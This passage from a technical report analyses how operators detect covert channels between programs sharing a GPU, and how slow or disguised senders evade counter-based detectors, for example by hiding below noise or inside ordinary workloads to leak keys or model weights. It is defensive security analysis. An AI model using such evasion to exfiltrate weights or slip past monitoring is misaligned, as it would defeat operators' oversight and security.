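In the Kepler channel over the special function units, the sender made each of the receiver's operations take about 1.33 times as long. A detector that used only the size of the slowdown would rank most of these innocent cases as more suspicious than the real channel.

A customer could also set off an alarm just by changing the size of a program's input, because a small change in size can greatly change how much programs slow each other. The two copying programs did not slow each other when each copied up to 8 megabytes. At 16 megabytes their data no longer fitted in the L2 cache together, and the slowdown peaked at 2.15×. Beyond 26 megabytes it settled at about 1.12×, because even a single copy no longer benefited much from the cache.

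The interference can also recur regularly. In a one-layer version of Gemma, a moderate arithmetic load strongly slowed only nine of the kernels that generate a token. A language model runs the same sequence of kernels for every token, so in the full model such slowdowns would recur about 150 times a second. CC-Hunter's check for recurring bursts would not rule out a pair of workloads like this as a covert channel.

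Elvinger and colleagues chose their benchmarks to cause interference, and most pairs of real customers' programs may interfere less. They didn't test a detector, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms to expect.

The cause of a slowdown may even lie outside the GPU. In *Blink* (2026), a file-compression program on the host's CPU cut a language model's throughput on an H100 by a factor of 3.8, because it competed with the serving software for the CPU's caches and memory. The model's kernels probably started late and irregularly, which an anomaly detector could mistake for the effect of another GPU program.

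### Errors in the counts

Performance counters can also be wrong. Das, Werner and colleagues (2019), in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, tested the counters of three generations of Intel CPUs on 21 short programs whose correct counts they could work out. The counters recorded at least one extra instruction and one extra branch (a jump to another part of the code) for every program.

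Some errors were much larger. One program wrote to memory a million times using a repeated instruction, but the counter showed only 253 instructions. It also showed 246 branches, although the program had none. In further tests, the extra counts matched the number of page faults, which occur when a program uses memory that the operating system hasn't yet made available to it. The number of page faults can differ between runs, so the same program can produce different counts.

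According to Das and colleagues, variations of 1 to 5 per cent in the counts can seriously weaken a detector that relies on small differences. Only four of the 41 security papers they reviewed acknowledged that counts can vary between identical runs, and none tried to correct the errors. More than 45 per cent of the papers they reviewed in fields such as performance analysis and high-performance computing did not recommend using the counters.

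They also tested a published method for detecting return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together fragments of a program's existing code. It raised 79 correct alarms and 2,019 false ones, so fewer than 4 per cent were real. In a separate test on harmless code, only 0.007 per cent of the method's checks raised a false alarm, but a million checks at that rate would produce 70 false alarms.

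Monitoring software can also add errors. A CPU counter keeps counting when the processor switches to another program, so the software has to save and restore the count at every switch. Das and colleagues compared methods with and without this step in a test that sorted recordings into 14 malware families and one web browser. Saving and restoring the count raised one classifier's combined accuracy score by about 8 percentage points overall and by 32 points for one family.

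A time-sliced GPU has a similar problem, because a monitor that assigns some counts to the wrong turn could make one program's work look like another's. With the 2-millisecond turns that Kim and colleagues measured, a busy five-second window contains at least 2,500 turns.

The faults that Das and colleagues found apply to Intel CPUs, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable study of NVIDIA's counters. Before setting a threshold, an operator could check the counters by running kernels with a known number of instructions and memory reads, both alone and beside other programs. Laboratory results are a poor substitute for these checks. Zhu, Yarom and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?* that most promising results in that field are unlikely to hold up in realistic use.

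### Automatic responses

False alarms do less harm when the response is automatic and mild, as with COTSknight and GPUGuard. *Fight Hardware with Hardware* (2024) describes a detector for CPU attacks that only slows suspected programs. *LEASH* (2021) gives suspected threads less processor time, so the receiver in a covert channel can't take enough timing measurements and the channel becomes slower and less reliable.

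On a commercial GPU, an operator needs a way to separate programs while they are running, with little slowdown. GPUGuard's method requires hardware that these chips don't have. NVIDIA's green contexts, a feature that reserves separate SMs for different work, come closer to meeting this need. When Elvinger and colleagues used them to confine Llama to 64 of an H100's 132 SMs, the time per token rose 19 per cent, from 14.2 to 16.9 milliseconds. But the programs still shared the L2 cache and main memory, so covert channels through them would remain. The team also applied the feature within its own modified serving software, whereas an operator would have to impose it on separate customers.

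MPS can limit how many SMs each program uses, but Elvinger and colleagues point out that this limit doesn't keep the programs on different SMs. A sender and receiver could each stay within it and still run on the same SM.

If only about 0.1 per cent of alarms are real, a stronger response, such as suspending a customer's account, would be hard to justify.

### A second test

An operator can also use the detector as a low-overhead first filter and examine only the flagged pairs more closely. *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2018) describes a CPU detector that counts cache misses and, when they exceed a threshold, briefly samples the memory addresses that programs use. False alarms in the first stage have little effect because they only trigger this second check.

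Suppose the first stage has GPUGuard's error rates, and the second stage catches 99 per cent of the channels that the first stage flags while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the innocent pairs passed to it. Of the 850 false alarms, 8 or 9 would remain, and about 10 per cent of the final alarms would be real. Checking the final alarms at ten minutes each would take about an hour and a half, instead of 142 hours without the second stage. For half of the final alarms to be real, the second stage could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 850 innocent pairs.

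This calculation assumes that the second test makes different mistakes from the first. If it reads the same counters, both tests will probably flag a pair of innocent programs with regular bursts. Running each suspected program alongside a different one would provide more independent evidence, but the operator would need spare GPUs and permission to move customers' jobs.

### Thresholds for each workload

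Some false alarms come from applying one threshold to very different programs. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) shows how recordings from real use can help set a better threshold. It describes a detector for Spectre attacks on the production servers of Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' scripts. The team took more than 50,000 samples and assumed that none contained an attack. The average false positive rate was 0.26 per cent at one threshold and zero at a threshold eight times higher.

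Even if those samples were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.006 per cent. At that rate, at least half of the alarms would be real if one sample in 10,000 were an attack, provided that the detector still caught nearly every attack at the higher threshold. But the result comes from short scripts on CPUs, and GPU workloads may be harder to separate from attacks.

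A GPU operator would need separate thresholds for each type of workload on each GPU model. NVIDIA's libraries use different kernels on different chips, so Elvinger and colleagues recommend measuring a workload again whenever it moves to another GPU model. These measurements can take minutes to hours, which they consider acceptable for a model that will run for a long time. That time would be harder to justify for a customer's one-off job.

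Contention also depends on which programs run together, and 200 workloads form 19,900 pairs. To avoid testing every pair, Elvinger and colleagues propose software that measures each workload separately and predicts how much any two would slow each other down. They intend it for scheduling, but an operator could also use it to flag only pairs that interfere much more than predicted.

Such predictions would need to cover many kinds of hardware use. In one of the team's experiments, two copies of an arithmetic kernel each filled only 6.25 per cent of an H100's warp slots, but each took 1.73 times as long when they ran together.

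## Can a slow or disguised channel escape detection?

Raising the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms also lets senders do more without being detected. A sender can stay below the threshold by signalling so slowly that its effect is lost in normal variation, or by making its activity resemble an ordinary program's. Both methods sacrifice some speed or accuracy, and the size of that loss determines how much the channel can leak while hidden.

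### How long a weak signal takes to show

Suppose an operator counts the cache misses on one SM in one-second windows. Without signalling, the count varies around a known average with a standard deviation of $s$, a measure of how far the windows typically lie from the average. A sender adds $d$ misses per window. If $d$ is much smaller than $s$, a single window reveals almost nothing, but the operator can average many of them. Random variations partly cancel out, so the average of $n$ independent windows has a standard deviation of only $s/\sqrt{n}$. The extra misses stand out by three standard deviations when $d = 3s/\sqrt{n}$, which gives

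$$n = 9\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

With $s = 100$, the operator needs 900 windows to notice 10 extra misses per window, and 90,000 windows to notice one extra miss per window. The table assumes that each bit causes 10 extra misses on average.

| Signalling rate | Extra misses per window | Time until the signal stands out | Bits sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 b/s | 100 | 9 seconds | 90 |
| 1 b/s | 10 | 15 minutes | 900 |
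| 0.1 b/s | 1 | 25 hours | 9,000 |

If the sender slows to a tenth of its speed, the operator needs 100 times as long to detect the channel, so ten times as many bits leak before detection. At 10 bits per second, the operator would detect the channel before the sender could leak a full 256-bit encryption key, but at 1 bit per second the sender would finish in a little over four minutes, well before detection.

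Three standard deviations is also a lenient standard. At that alarm threshold, an innocent program triggers the alarm in about 0.13 per cent of tests, but a signal of exactly that average strength triggers it only half the time. Catching about 98 per cent of such signals takes $25(s/d)^2$ windows. For ten extra misses, that means 2,500 windows instead of 900.

These figures assume independent windows and a steady, known normal average. If the average drifts by two misses over a day because customers change their inputs, the operator can't reliably detect a sender that adds one miss, however long the monitoring lasts. Kimpson's out-of-date references show that such drift is a realistic problem.

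### The square-root law

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a general limit of this type for radio. A warden tries to detect whether a sender is transmitting to a receiver, and random noise affects what the warden and the receiver hear. In $n$ uses of the channel, the sender can reliably send a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ while the warden does hardly better than guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than that, then as $n$ grows, either the warden detects the sender almost every time or the receiver cannot read the message reliably.

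"Hardly better than guessing" means here that the warden's probability of a false alarm and its probability of missing a transmission add up to at least $1-\epsilon$, where the sender can make $\epsilon$ as small as it likes. For a warden that guesses at random, they add up to 1.

The square root comes from how the warden's evidence accumulates. Bash and colleagues compare noise alone with noise plus a signal using relative entropy, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart. For a weak signal of average power $P$ and warden's noise of power $\sigma^2$, the relative entropy is about $P^2/4\sigma^4$ per use of the channel, and it adds up over $n$ uses. To keep the total below a fixed limit, the sender has to reduce $P$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The information received per use is roughly proportional to $P$, so the total information grows as $n \times 1/\sqrt{n}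 = \sqrt{n}$.

If the warden's two error probabilities must add up to at least 0.9 and the warden and receiver have the same noise, then under the formula the sender can hide about 200 bits in a million channel uses and about 2,000 in a hundred million. The first Kepler cache channel had about 42,000 uses per second, or 3.6 billion a day. If the formula applied to it, the sender could hide about 12,000 bits a day, enough for about 47 keys of 256 bits.

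The warden can enforce the limit with a detector that measures only average power, without knowing the sender's code. The sender cannot get around the limit by transmitting faster and repeating failed messages.

The proof assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one use of the channel to the next. It also assumes that the sender knows a minimum level for the warden's noise, that the warden only listens, and that the sender and receiver share a secret the warden doesn't know. Colluding programs can easily meet this last condition by agreeing on a secret in advance.

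### How well the law fits a GPU

On a GPU, the noise is the activity of other programs, which comes in bursts and often repeats. The operator rarely knows exactly what this activity normally looks like, and that uncertainty can help the sender. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and Zhou, 2016) describes an earlier finding that the square-root law can fail when the warden doesn't know its own noise power. The sender can then send at a constant rate, so the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to time.

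*From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) lists other exceptions, such as a helper who creates interference. Another arises when a mixture of other behaviours looks the same to the warden as innocent behaviour. Suppose a monitor records only whether each window is busy or quiet, and a program's normal work makes half of the windows busy. The program can also do two other kinds of work, which make 30 and 70 per cent of windows busy. An even mixture of the two gives 50 per cent, so this monitor can't distinguish it from normal work. A receiver that can tell the two kinds of work apart could get messages at a constant rate.

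This exception is easier to satisfy when the sender can behave in many ways but the warden can get only a few different readings. Coarse GPU monitoring is therefore poorly suited to detecting these channels, because a program can use the hardware in many ways that produce the same once-a-second average.

The better an operator can predict a workload's activity, the less data a sender can hide in it. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) studied a warden that first subtracts all the public activity it can predict. The number of bits the sender can hide is proportional to the variance of what remains. If an operator's model of a workload explained half of the variance in a counter, the sender would lose half of its hidden capacity. However, the result holds only if the remaining noise follows a bell curve with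 a known variance, and few GPU counters are likely to meet that condition.

The law is therefore a better guide to how slowly hidden capacity grows than to how many bits a real GPU channel could hide.

### What a slow channel is worth

A few thousand bits are more than enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key but useless for leaking a terabyte of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The table compares these two cases.

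| Rate | Example | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 b/s | The Orange Book's lowest mark for auditing | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 20 b/s | Main-memory channel between two GPUs | 13 seconds | 13,000 years |
| 42 kb/s | First Kepler cache channel | 6 milliseconds | 6 years |
| 4 Mb/s | Roughly the fastest Kepler channel | 64 microseconds | 23 days |
| 44 Mb/s | Tag-lookup channel on an H100 | 6 microseconds | 2 days |

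An operator who limits senders to a few bits per second protects the weights almost completely, even if the detector never catches the slow channel. Long transfers also give a detector plenty of data. If the average miss count is steady and the standard deviation is 100 misses per one-second window, 23 days of readings would reveal a shift of only 0.2 misses per window.

The same operator has barely protected the key. A sender that can't leak the weights might instead leak the key that decrypts an encrypted copy of them, which would be just as damaging if its accomplices could get that copy.

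### Hiding in background noise

Unlike the receiver in the radio model, a receiver that depends on contention can't listen without leaving a trace. Hunger, Kazdagli and colleagues explain the difference with a "bucket model" in *Understanding Contention-Based Channels and Using Them for Defense* (2015). Each program can fill a shared bucket with its own water, which replaces whatever was there, or check whether its water is still there. To read a bit, a program first has to fill the bucket so that it can later check whether another program has replaced the water.

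Without background noise, two cooperating programs can detect an eavesdropper by sending a 0 as the pair 01 and a 1 as the pair 10. Eavesdropping can turn a 0 within a pair into a 1, but never the reverse, because no program can put back another's data. If eavesdropping turns 01 into 11, the receiver gets an invalid pair. The eavesdropper has a one-in-two chance of being exposed with each bit it reads, and a 99.9 per cent chance after ten bits.

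Background noise makes detection uncertain, because a harmless program sharing the hardware can cause the same disturbance as an eavesdropper. Hunger and colleagues measured this effect on an Intel desktop processor, using a detector in one virtual machine that timed its own memory loads to find an eavesdropper in another. The detector caught nearly every eavesdropper that took 50,000 readings a second. When the eavesdropper paused for 100 microseconds between readings, its rate fell to about 10,000 a second and the detection rate fell to around 40 per cent.

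The eavesdropper in this experiment could return to full speed once it noticed that the detector had stopped, so the team made the detector imitate the memory loads of an ordinary web server. The eavesdropper then found it hard to tell when the detector was running, and the detector worked almost as well as before. A GPU operator who reads counters from the host already has much of this advantage, as long as customers can't see when monitoring is on. Two colluding programs would then have to signal slowly all the time to avoid detection.

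The eavesdropper wanted to spy on a program that did not cooperate, so we can infer little from the 40 per cent figure about a covert channel on a GPU. But the experiment shows that even a fivefold slowdown can hide much of a contention signal from a detector that works well at full speed.

### Hiding inside an ordinary program

A disguised attack doesn't have to be slow if it avoids the events that the detector counts. Flush+Reload, used in many older cache attacks, removes shared data from the cache, waits, and then reads the data to see whether the victim has reloaded it. This causes the attacker many cache misses. Flush+Flush skips the read and times the removal instead, which takes longer if the data is in the cache. The doctoral thesis *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) describes it as faster and stealthier because the attacker makes no memory accesses of its own. *WaitWatcher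 & WaitGuard* (Lamster, Rauscher and colleagues, 2025) reports that the inventors of Flush+Flush also used it for a fast covert channel that largely escaped detection.

An attack can also produce the usual events but mix them with so much ordinary work that they hardly affect the totals. Kosasih, Zhu, Yarom and colleagues tested this on CPUs in the 2024 review *Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?*. An earlier version, *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023), gives detailed results.

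Kosasih examined 48 papers on counter-based detectors and found four common weaknesses:

- **Accuracy:** Nine papers didn't measure it, and 32 of the other 39 reported false alarms.
- **Slowdown:** Only three papers measured it fairly, by making sure that the detector and the test program competed for the same processor core. Kosasih's own detector slowed a benchmark by 3.4 per cent when they could use different cores and by 51.7 per cent when they had to share one.
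- **Detection time:** Sixteen papers measured it. Another 15 gave only the time between counter readings, and the rest gave nothing.
- **Hidden attacks:** Only eight papers tested an attack that someone had modified to avoid detection, and 26 didn't mention the possibility.

None of the 48 papers met all four standards. The accuracy standard was unusually strict because it required a false positive rate of zero, although a small test can produce that result by chance. The lack of tests against hidden attacks is a more serious problem, because real attackers have good reason to hide.

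Kosasih could get only two of the published detectors to work and therefore built another of the same type. The new detector reads the cache counters of every program ten times a second and classifies the readings with a neural network. In a test, it correctly classified all 1,000 attacks and all 1,000 harmless runs.

Reading the counters more often made the detector worse. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, it failed to detect 43 per cent of attacks. With one every millisecond, it failed to detect 42 per cent and also flagged 2.8 per cent of harmless runs. Kosasih attributes this to short phases with very many or very few misses, which occur in both ordinary programs and attacks. Faster sampling can help a detector that looks for a rhythm over time, but it doesn't necessarily help one that classifies short stretches of activity.

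Kosasih then placed the attacks inside a compiler benchmark, which did its normal work and ran the attack code only at rare, random moments. The detector, which had caught every plain attack, caught none of the hidden ones. One of the two published detectors also fell to a detection rate of zero. The other flagged every hidden attack, but it also flagged the unmodified compiler every time.

Retraining didn't solve the problem. After Kosasih added hidden attacks to the training examples, the detector caught all of them but also flagged all 1,000 harmless runs, because it couldn't distinguish the compiler with an attack from the compiler without one.

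The disguise slowed the attack. The most active version needed just under six minutes to collect enough data to recover a decryption key, and the least active needed about 18 hours. Kosasih recovered 436 of the key's 459 bits correctly. Even the most active version escaped detection every time, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a disguised attack could run without this detector flagging it.

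The 2024 review found no statistically significant change in the counters during such an attack, and concluded that counters can't detect it. That conclusion may be too general, because statistical significance depends on the amount of data. Each detector in Kosasih's tests had at most ten seconds to produce a result. If it had pooled readings over the whole six-minute attack, it could have detected a shift about six times smaller, assuming a steady average. But it would also have needed readings from a clean copy of the program, and a customer hiding a sender has no reason to supply one.

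The disguise might hinder colluding programs even less. Kosasih's attacker didn't know when the victim would use its key, so its recordings could start at any point and captured only part of it. A sender and receiver can agree on their timing, so they would probably waste fewer attempts.

### Watching the victim instead

Both tricks hide the attacker's activity, but a successful attack still has to affect the victim. In *PREDATOR* (2022), Wu, McCamant and colleagues built a detector for Intel processors that monitors the victim. It samples individual cache events and the memory addresses involved, rather than relying on totals. Before use, it records at which addresses the protected program normally causes these events, both on an otherwise idle machine and alongside other programs. While the program runs, the detector estimates the current level of interference and raises an alarm if any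 address has far more events than expected.

PREDATOR can distinguish an attack from ordinary interference because a busy neighbour evicts data all over the cache, while an attacker repeatedly evicts the few pieces that reveal the secret. On a server processor running 20 other programs, it detected Flush+Flush attacks on two encryption programs with F1 scores of 99.9 per cent. Its sampling slowed the protected programs by about 10 per cent.

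PREDATOR also detected slow attacks if it kept its records between rounds of encryption. It then caught an attack slowed by a factor of $k$ within $k$ rounds, up to a factor of 256, the highest tested. If it used records from only one round, an attacker could escape by slowing down by a factor of 16.

According to the averaging formula, an attack slowed by a factor of $k$ should take $k^2$ times as long to detect. PREDATOR probably did better because the addresses it watches have very few unexpected events when nobody is attacking. With almost no background, a detector needs only a fixed number of suspicious events, however long they take to accumulate. Slowing down then delays the alarm but doesn't let the attacker leak more before it is raised. A GPU operator would have the same advantage if there were a counter that the channel raised and ordinary programs hardly ever did.

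WaitGuard, a detector built by Lamster and colleagues, relies on an Intel instruction that lets a thread sleep until another program writes to a chosen cache line. On some Intel server processors, the thread also wakes when another program removes the line from the cache, as Flush+Reload and Flush+Flush do. WaitGuard then times a read of the line and reports an attack if the read is slow and the thread has been waking unusually early. The processor's clock is the only performance counter it uses.

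In tests on an Intel Xeon server, WaitGuard detected more than 99.9 per cent of attacks, with a false positive rate below 1 per cent even under heavy load. The tests included a hidden attack, modelled on Kosasih's, that targeted only 0.2 per cent of encryptions. To catch it, WaitGuard had to average two waiting times instead of 16, because the longer average smoothed out the rare attacks.

One thread can watch only one cache line at a time, and the detection rate fell as a single thread rotated among more lines. WaitGuard also covers only attacks that use the removal instruction, not those that evict data by filling the cache, as the Kepler cache channel does.

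### When there is no victim

Both detectors need the cooperation of the victim program's owner, who knows which data is secret, supplies the addresses to watch, and lets the detector run inside the program. A covert channel has no such victim, because the sender causes the contention on purpose and the receiver's extra cache misses carry the message. The people running the sender and receiver would not give the operator a truthful list of addresses or an accurate record of either program's normal behaviour, and they could agree to use different addresses for every message.

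The operator could instead run a small program as bait. In the bucket model, any pair that used the same bucket would throw out the operator's water. Hunger and colleagues describe HomeAlone, an earlier system based on this principle. A customer's virtual machines leave certain parts of the cache untouched, and the detector treats disturbances there as a sign that someone else is using the machine.

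HomeAlone is meant for a customer who has rented a whole machine, which nobody else should be using. On a shared GPU, other customers may legitimately use the cache, so a disturbance would show only that somebody had used it. To cover the L1 caches of an H100, the operator would also need to run the probe on all 132 SMs, where it would take resources from customers.

If an attacker took over an honest customer's program and used it as a sender, victim-side detectors wouldn't help either. They look for outsiders who disturb the program's secrets, but this sender would already have access to them.

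### Rate, errors and visibility

Chen and Venkataramani argued that noise that disguises a channel also harms the receiver. Wu and colleagues measured this effect on cache side channels. On a quiet machine, an attacker using Flush+Reload read a bit of the victim's activity correctly 92 per cent of the time. With three memory-intensive programs running and two others using the same encryption library, this fell to 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

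Errors slow a channel down without closing it, because the sender can add redundancy to the message. If each transmitted bit has an independent chance $p$ of arriving wrong, the most information that one use of the channel can carry is

$$C = 1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The next table shows the minimum number of uses a 256-bit key would need, and how long those uses would take at 42,000 per second, the rate of the first Kepler cache channel.

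| Bits that arrive wrong | Information per use | Uses for a 256-bit key | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 bits | 280 | 7 milliseconds |
| 8% | 0.60 bits | 430 | 10 milliseconds |
| 36% | 0.06 bits | 4,500 | 0.1 seconds |
| 49% | 0.0003 bits | 890,000 | 21 seconds |

The middle rows match the error rates that Wu and colleagues measured. The noise in their experiment would slow a covert channel by a factor of about ten, a modest obstacle for a fast one. Even if the receiver did barely better than guessing, a key could in theory get through in less than half a minute.

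A sender may accept errors in order to send more information overall. The memory-bus channel that Hunger and colleagues built carried the most information at 1.1 million uses per second, although each use carried only about half a bit. At lower speeds it made fewer errors but carried less in total.

A sender can therefore trade speed, accuracy and visibility against one another. Weaker contention is harder for the operator to see, but it causes more errors, so the sender has to use the channel more times for each bit. If the sender spreads those uses over a longer time, the message arrives later. A key is short enough to leak despite these delays, but a terabyte would take too long if the sender weakened the contention or spread out its uses much.

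It is unclear whether anyone has tested a GPU detector against a sender that deliberately slows down or imitates ordinary work. The CPU results may not carry over directly to GPUs. Heavy contention among ordinary GPU kernels should make a weak signal harder for the operator to find, but should also cause more errors at the receiver. A useful test would run the same channel at many speeds and signal strengths beside real customer workloads, and count the bits received correctly before the first alarm.
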